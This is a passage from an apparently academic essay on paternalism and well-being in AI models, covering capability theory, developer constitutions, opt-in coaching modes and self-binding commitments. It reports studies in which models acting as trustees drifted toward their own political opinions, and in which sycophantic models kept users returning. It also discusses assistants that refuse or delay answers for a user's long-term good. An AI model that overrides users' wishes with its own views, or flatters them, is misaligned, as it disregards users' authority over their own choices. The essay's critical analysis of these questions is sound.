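Nussbaum replies that her list is partial and political, and contains no claims about God or the soul. She hopes people can reach an *overlapping consensus* on it, John Rawls's term for agreement on political principles among people who hold them for different reasons. A Catholic might value practical reason because God gave people free will, and an atheist because people have nothing else to guide them. Nussbaum also keeps the items general so that each country can decide the details through its own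 politics.

Sen offers no fixed list of capabilities. He accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty, but he objects to theorists setting a single list for every purpose, without public discussion or room for later changes.

A developer will find it harder than a state to claim that its account of what is good is only partial. A national constitution can guarantee basic entitlements and leave people's marriages, prayers and jokes alone, but users ask assistants about all of these. Every answer has some tone and emphasis, and the developer has to choose which to train into the model. Anthropic therefore describes a whole character for Claude, which goes well beyond what Nussbaum asks a state to endorse.

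Anthropic comes close to claiming an overlapping consensus. It admits that its approach to ethics isn't fully neutral, and aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". That is a prediction about other people's views, and critics dispute it. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the ethics of Anthropic's constitution "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern.

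If this is right, warnings against paternalism aren't neutral either. When the woman asks what her elders teach about marriage, an assistant that means only to respect her autonomy might remind her that she has a right to decide for herself.

In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give the terms a source outside the company, and it fits Nussbaum's description of her theory as a kind of human rights approach. But human rights law gives much clearer guidance on whether a child can go to school than on whether an adult should write her own essay.

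The largest difference is in authority. Nussbaum's list would bind people only through governments that citizens can vote out and courts they can appeal to, whereas users can't amend a developer's document. They can at least criticise it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives this as one reason for publishing the Spec, since people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does in order to question it.

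A developer can argue that it needs no mandate because its users are free to leave. That argument applies to the hermit only if he notices the suggestions and can find an assistant that doesn't make them.

Competition can also reward assistants that are bad for users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a model that took their side, though it made them less inclined to repair a quarrel. A market could therefore protect users from unwanted lessons and still give them an assistant that weakens their judgment. Customers who threaten to leave can influence a company, as GPT-4o's subscribers did, but an isolated user on a free plan has much less influence. Being able to leave is valuable because it lets people avoid a company's view of what is good for them, but it doesn't give them a part in forming that view.

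### When a model judges long-term interests

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how a model's own opinions affect its judgment of what is good for someone. They borrowed political theory's distinction between a *delegate*, who votes as the people she represents would vote, and a *trustee*, who votes for what she thinks is best for them.

The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on each person's behalf. As delegates, they predicted how the person would vote on a proposal. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, they did so for six successive five-year periods, which the researchers combined as

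$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the estimate for period $t$ and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the future. The trustee chose the vote with the higher total. Suppose a "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the other five, while a "no" scores 50 throughout. If only the first period counts ($\alpha = 0$), "no" wins by 50 to 40. If all periods count equally ($\alpha = 1$), "yes" wins by 340 to 300. Another version used one short-term and one long-term estimate.

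Some proposals were on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Others, such as raising immigration, were contested. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion, without giving it a biography. On contested proposals, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually moved towards that opinion:

| Votes on contested proposals | Matched the model's own opinion as delegate | Matched it as long-term trustee |
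|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Profiles earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When the models switched from predicting votes to judging long-term interests, support for more immigration rose from 59 percent to 92 percent. On settled topics, the switch mostly moved the models' votes towards expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, and votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles agreed with expert opinion 87 percent of the time, up from 68 percent.

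Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But on all the settled topics, the models' own opinions matched the experts', so a tendency to vote for their own opinions would explain both results. The experiment therefore can't show that trustees would follow the experts where a model's opinion was wrong. GPT-4o mini was also unreliable as a trustee. On a proposal to raise tariffs, it agreed with the expert view for 64 percent of profiles as a delegate but only 3 percent as a trustee.

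No real voters took part, so nobody knows whether the trustees served anyone's interests or whether the delegates predicted votes correctly. The proposals were about American politics, but an assistant that withholds an essay for the student's long-term good has to make the same kind of estimate, and people disagree about whether an adult should practise writing. If the estimate drifts towards the model's own opinions, the assistant will most often override the people who differ most from the model, as the hermit probably does.

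The experiment also bears on the argument that users can leave an assistant they dislike. Models from two competing companies both leaned liberal on contested issues, so switching between them would have changed less than a user might expect. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee-like assistants could concentrate decisions among a few developers, and they want users to be told explicitly about any such role.

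### Letting users and the public set the aims

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in their own names, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They believe that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, so they would let users and communities decide what an assistant should aim at. They contrast *consented guidance*, where a user authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

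To make this practical, they propose a market in *middleware*, software that sits between a general model and its users and applies a chosen set of norms. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community could decide how strict its assistant should be.

Middleware would help the hermit more than it would help a young woman in the community that prizes obedience. If her elders chose the package, it might answer her question about marriage as they wished, even if she had begun to doubt them. Laukkonen and colleagues want groups to be able to copy a system, change it and leave, but she would need to be able to leave the group's system on her own. Nussbaum's insistence on practical reason looked intrusive when the woman only wanted to know the teaching, but it would protect her here.

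The general model would still influence the result. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that current models can be steered towards different groups' opinions only to a limited extent. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. One measure they suggest is whether an assistant helps a user complete a task while building the user's skills to do it, or at least supervise it, without help. This measure suits a learner, but under it an assistant that simply wrote janswist's game would have failed him.

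Developers have also consulted the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with Anthropic to recruit about a thousand demographically representative people. The participants drafted and voted on principles through Polis, an online discussion platform. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles, and the model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests.

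The same organisation ran an assembly for OpenAI in 2023, in which about as many people ranked the risks of AI and included overreliance among their concerns. OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their opinions differed from its policies. It rejected some of their proposals, including letting users generate erotica and tailored political content, as too risky.

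These exercises partly meet Sen's demand for public discussion. But the company still chooses whether to ask, what to ask and which answers to accept, so it gains advice and some legitimacy rather than a mandate. Laukkonen and colleagues also think the exercises have focused too much on risks. They want developers to ask which capacities models should build in their users, and how communities that disagree about the good life can themselves shape the models that serve them.

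Even a well-run consultation on those questions wouldn't settle what an assistant should do for an unusual person. Most people value friendship, so a representative group of a thousand people, which might not include a single hermit, could easily vote for an assistant that encourages friendship.

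## Opt-in coaching and the power to override it

If public consultation can't settle what an assistant should do for an unusual person, developers could let each person decide for herself. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold proposed that companies do this by offering at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next answer.

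The user would pick a role for the assistant. A *concierge* does what she asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why by citing evidence or her stated goals, without moralising. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles whenever she likes.

The proposal covers personal guidance, such as advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. For coding and summarising, Anderson and colleagues think users' immediate preferences are a reasonable target, so the assistant would have written janswist's skid-mark code. They are more concerned about someone who keeps asking whether a silent date has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer each time, but hearing it for weeks can keep her from facing the truth. To detect this, developers would ask consenting users,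 days or weeks later, about any regrets and their progress towards their goals, and eventually train on the answers.

Nobody has built an opt-in coaching mode, and its aim is open to dispute. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that assistants shouldn't harm users' well-being, but takes no position on whether they should generally try to improve it. Anderson and colleagues also cite Nussbaum for the view that well-being concerns reaching one's full human potential. But her political theory requires only a threshold level of each capability, so a coach that aimed at full potential would go well beyond what the theory requires.

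### The answer to the charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues accept that training for well-being builds in contested values and that pushback can become coercive. They rely on choice, transparency and the override to prevent this. In Gerald Dworkin's terms, users who choose the mode give the consent that paternalism lacks, and the override removes most of the interference.

They admit this doesn't remove all paternalism, because "defaults, labels, and interface framing can still steer users", and they want someone to audit these choices. Their own proposed labels could steer people, since "well-being mode" implies that the ordinary mode is bad for you, and some people would feel lazy asking for a concierge. A company could measure this by randomly assigning users different names for the same three roles and counting how often each role is picked.

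One of their comparisons also fits the proposal badly. They say we trust people who will tell us what we don't want to hear, and their examples include a parent who refuses a child sweets. The child didn't choose the parent and can't overrule her. A therapist is a better comparison, because a client can leave.

In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It might then slow the conversation down, name the pattern or ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. Someone who chose a concierge in order to be left alone has much more reason to complain about this than someone who chose a coach.

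### Autonomy-supportive design

A coach can't make anyone practise, so its success depends on whether people adopt the aim as their own. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan study how this happens. *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains* (Deci and Ryan, 2008) summarises their self-determination theory, which distinguishes *autonomous* motivation, where a person acts from interest or for reasons she accepts, from *controlled* motivation, where she acts under pressure. A person can act autonomously in this sense while being helped, as a student does when she gladly follows a coach's plan.

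People can also adopt aims that began with someone else. *Facilitating Internalization* describes two ways this happens. In *introjection*, a person takes in a rule without accepting it as her own, like a student who drafts her own essays because she would feel guilty otherwise. In *integration*, the rule becomes part of how she sees herself, like a student who drafts them because she wants to be able to argue. The paper also reports an experiment in which people were more likely to keep regulating their behaviour on their own after someone had given them a meaningful reason, acknowledged their feelings and conveyed that they had a choice. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) write that challenges of the right difficulty, informative feedback and personal involvement also help.

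*Autonomy-supportive design* applies these findings to products. Suppose the evening student has chosen a coach and asks for an opening paragraph. If the coach tells her she ought to write it herself, the pressure may provoke reactance. It could instead remind her that she wanted to get better at openings, acknowledge that they are tedious to write at this hour, and let her choose between trying one sentence and getting the whole paragraph now.

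Coaching techniques that help a user pursue a goal she chose would also work for one she never chose. An assistant can appear to offer her a choice while making the alternative hard to find. If she came to value daily writing practice as a result, the technique would have succeeded, but her new enthusiasm wouldn't show that she had agreed to the coaching. She needs a working way to override it as well as respectful wording.

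### Experiments on style, choice and timing

A supportive style seems to change how people feel about a goal sooner than it changes what they do. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared several coaching agents and found that the facilitative ones got higher and more consistent ratings for helping people set goals. In *Bloom* (2025), people used an exercise app with a conversational coach. Many said its collaborative tone made them enjoy activity more and judge themselves less harshly. But in the short term, people with the coach weren't much more active than people whose app had no language model.

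In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested whether students learn more if they have to read alone before using an AI tutor. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had the tutor throughout, a second had to read alone for the first ten minutes, and a third had only the text. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 above, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected the wait to help. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 (p = 0.066), so the evidence that waiting did harm is only suggestive.

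Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor opened, while the others started using it gradually. Players in the chess experiment learned less when they could ask for help at any time, which seems to conflict with this result, but their help button revealed the solution. This tutor explained a text and couldn't answer the test questions. Letting learners choose when to get help may therefore be good for them when the help is an explanation rather than a solution.

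*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* suggests that the effect of choice also depends on the learner. It reports two five-week experiments in high-school physics, one with compulsory help and one with help on demand. The significant effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Students | Compulsory help | Help on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low achievers | Results rose by 0.67 with AI hints | Autonomy fell by 0.38 |
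| Medium achievers | Results fell by 0.54 with ordinary workbook answers | None reported |
| High achievers | Self-regulated learning fell by 0.48, with no gain in results | Results rose by 0.38, with no loss of autonomy |

"Autonomy" here means the ability to manage one's own learning, not the right to decide about it. The two experiments involved different students, so they did not compare compulsion with choice directly, and dividing the first experiment's 121 students by treatment and ability leaves small groups. These limits weaken the table's apparent support for compelling weak students and giving strong ones a choice.

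Making requests even slightly more burdensome can change how often people ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles used an AI more when requests were less burdensome, and those who used it did worse after losing access. Their worse performance may partly reflect who asked for help, since people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask.

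These experiments varied style, access, timing and cost, but didn't isolate the effect of giving a reason for pushback, which is central to Anderson and colleagues' proposal. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018) review research in which a rationale helps learners endorse a task, but they write about human teachers.

### Four kinds of consent

A user can agree to a particular intervention. If the assistant asks whether the evening student wants a hint or the answer, and she chooses a hint, it can withhold the answer for now. This is the clearest kind of consent but also the narrowest, since it doesn't cover the next question. A developer can abuse it by having the assistant ask again until she gives in, or ask when she is too tired to care. Being asked every time also becomes a burden, as it did for the insurance clerk.

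A user who switches on a coaching mode agrees to let it challenge her without asking permission each time, as existing study modes do. But she has agreed only to what the mode's description led her to expect, and only for as long as she can leave. A company could abuse her consent by describing the mode vaguely, or by making it stricter in an update without telling her. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies publish what each mode is optimised for and repeat their tests after major updates, which would help outsiders notice such abuse.

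Consent in advance, or *self-binding*, can justify resisting a wish the user is expressing now, which the first two kinds can't. It is also the easiest kind to exploit. A company could include a clause in its terms of service that lets it refuse anything it considers bad for her, and years later call its refusals her own decision. A parent or partner could also type the instruction while she was out of the room.

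*Hypothetical consent* is what she would agree to if she thought about it carefully. Anthropic appeals to a similar idea when it asks whether a user would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on Claude. Hypothetical consent can help an assistant interpret an unclear request, or justify a quick rescue when there is no time to ask, as with the man on the wrong train. But it is only a prediction of what she would agree to, so it can't justify overruling an answer she has given. Whoever makes the prediction can also imagine that she would come to share their view, as the models in Fulay and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

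### No answers before Friday

Suppose the evening student's handwritten exam is on Friday morning. On Monday, she tells the assistant not to give her model answers to the practice questions before Friday, whatever she says later. At ten on Thursday night, she is stuck on the third question and demands the answer.

*SwitchTube* (2026) uses the term *commitment interface* for software that people use to hold themselves to a goal, such as a browser extension that locks them out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day. They use it because they expect to give in later. The student has tried to turn her assistant into a commitment interface.

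The assistant could release her at once. People can normally cancel their own instructions, and a promise to oneself is easy to escape because the person who could insist on it is the one who wants to be let off. But immediate release makes Monday's instruction useless, and an assistant that accepted the instruction without warning her of this has misled her. Anderson and colleagues' coach has the same weakness. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the user can always override the coach, which means it can't protect her from a temptation like the chess players' button. The players who later said they would rather train without tips may have wanted a restriction they couldn't lift.

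Some evidence suggests that commitments work better when something enforces them. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online course that learners could enter only with a current booking. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier trial of unenforced scheduling had not. But the two studies took place in different settings, and the learners chose their study times but not the rule that locked them out.

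The assistant could instead refuse until Friday. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sing. The crew are right to obey his first order, because he knew the song would take away his judgment. But the student is only tired, and she may have learned something since Monday. Perhaps she has worked on the question for two hours and can't get further without seeing an answer, or the college has postponed the exam. Refusing is also least effective when she is most determined, since she can paste the question into another chatbot.

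A short delay is a compromise. The assistant reminds her of Monday's instruction, asks whether anything has changed and offers a hint. If she still wants the answer ten minutes later, the assistant gives it to her. The delay helps to distinguish a passing temptation, which may fade in that time, from a real need, which won't, though the two look the same in a chat window. *SwitchTube* cites a similar tool that makes people type a string of digits before they can open a distracting app.

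The delay takes up ten minutes of her last evening, and she may not use them well. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students about what they wanted from a tutor when they were stuck. Only 17.5 percent chose more time to think, though just 3 percent chose being given the answer. Fischer and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, although their students hadn't asked to wait.

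Monday's instruction doesn't have authority just because it came first. She may have given it out of guilt, or overestimated how much she could do in a week. It has authority if she was better placed to judge on Monday than she is on Thursday, which is plausible under these conditions:

- She gave the instruction freely and understood what it would block.
- She foresaw this kind of request and said how the assistant should treat it.
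- Nothing important has changed since then.
- The restriction ends soon, and a mistake would cost her little.

An instruction to refuse her all writing help for a year would fail the last condition and probably the third, because she might have to write a court statement during that time.

The assistant can avoid most of the difficulty by asking her on Monday whether it should release her, make her wait or refuse if she changes her mind. If she chooses refusal, it can refuse on Thursday without putting its own judgment in place of hers, unless she reports something she hadn't foreseen. If she never said, making her wait is easier to defend than refusing, because the assistant can use the delay to check which wish she wants it to follow.

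She may also ask for just one answer and promise to be strict again tomorrow. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that people who set the strictness of their own behaviour-change software weakened it over time but expected to strengthen it again soon, which gives the assistant some reason to doubt her promise. However, some of them may have learned that their first setting was too strict, and the student could have learned the same by Thursday.

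### People who never switch it on

An opt-in coach helps only people who choose it. Kumar, Tay and Anderson also worked on *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which asked 148 undergraduates to rank three chatbots for advice on a personal problem. Most preferred a friendly companion or an ordinary chatbot to a coach. The coach was most popular among students with middling well-being rather than those doing worst. The question was hypothetical and the students came from one university, but the result is awkward for a proposal that depends on people choosing to be challenged.

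People who seek feedback may not be the ones who need it, or may seek it at the wrong time. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a chess website. Stronger players asked for AI feedback more often, and players were far more likely to ask after a success than after a failure. Yet they played better after getting feedback on failures and worse after getting feedback on successes.

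People's choices about AI also depend on what others choose. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured how much parents would pay for an unrestricted AI subscription for their teenagers. The amount rose by more than 60 percent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 percent. Telling parents about the harm in the Turkish classrooms made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but hardly changed what they would pay. It also raised the share who would prefer that no students use AI, from 44 to 57 percent. The evening student might similarly want everyone on her course to use a coach but refuse to be the only one.

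Turning coaching on by default would reach far more people, but most of them wouldn't have consented to it. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 100 would turn the coach on if it were off by default, and 100 would turn it off if it were on by default. The coach would then have 100 users under the first default and 900 under the second. The other 800 would leave either setting unchanged, so their silence can't count as agreement to the developer's choice.

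A majority can't consent for everyone else either. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, 54.9 percent of students wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. That is a good reason to offer those students such a tutor, but the remaining students didn't ask for one.

Developers could instead have no default and ask each new user which role she wants, describing all three neutrally and letting her skip the question. Some people who would benefit from a coach would still choose the concierge, but the assistant could mention the coach again if they said they were unhappy with how things were going.
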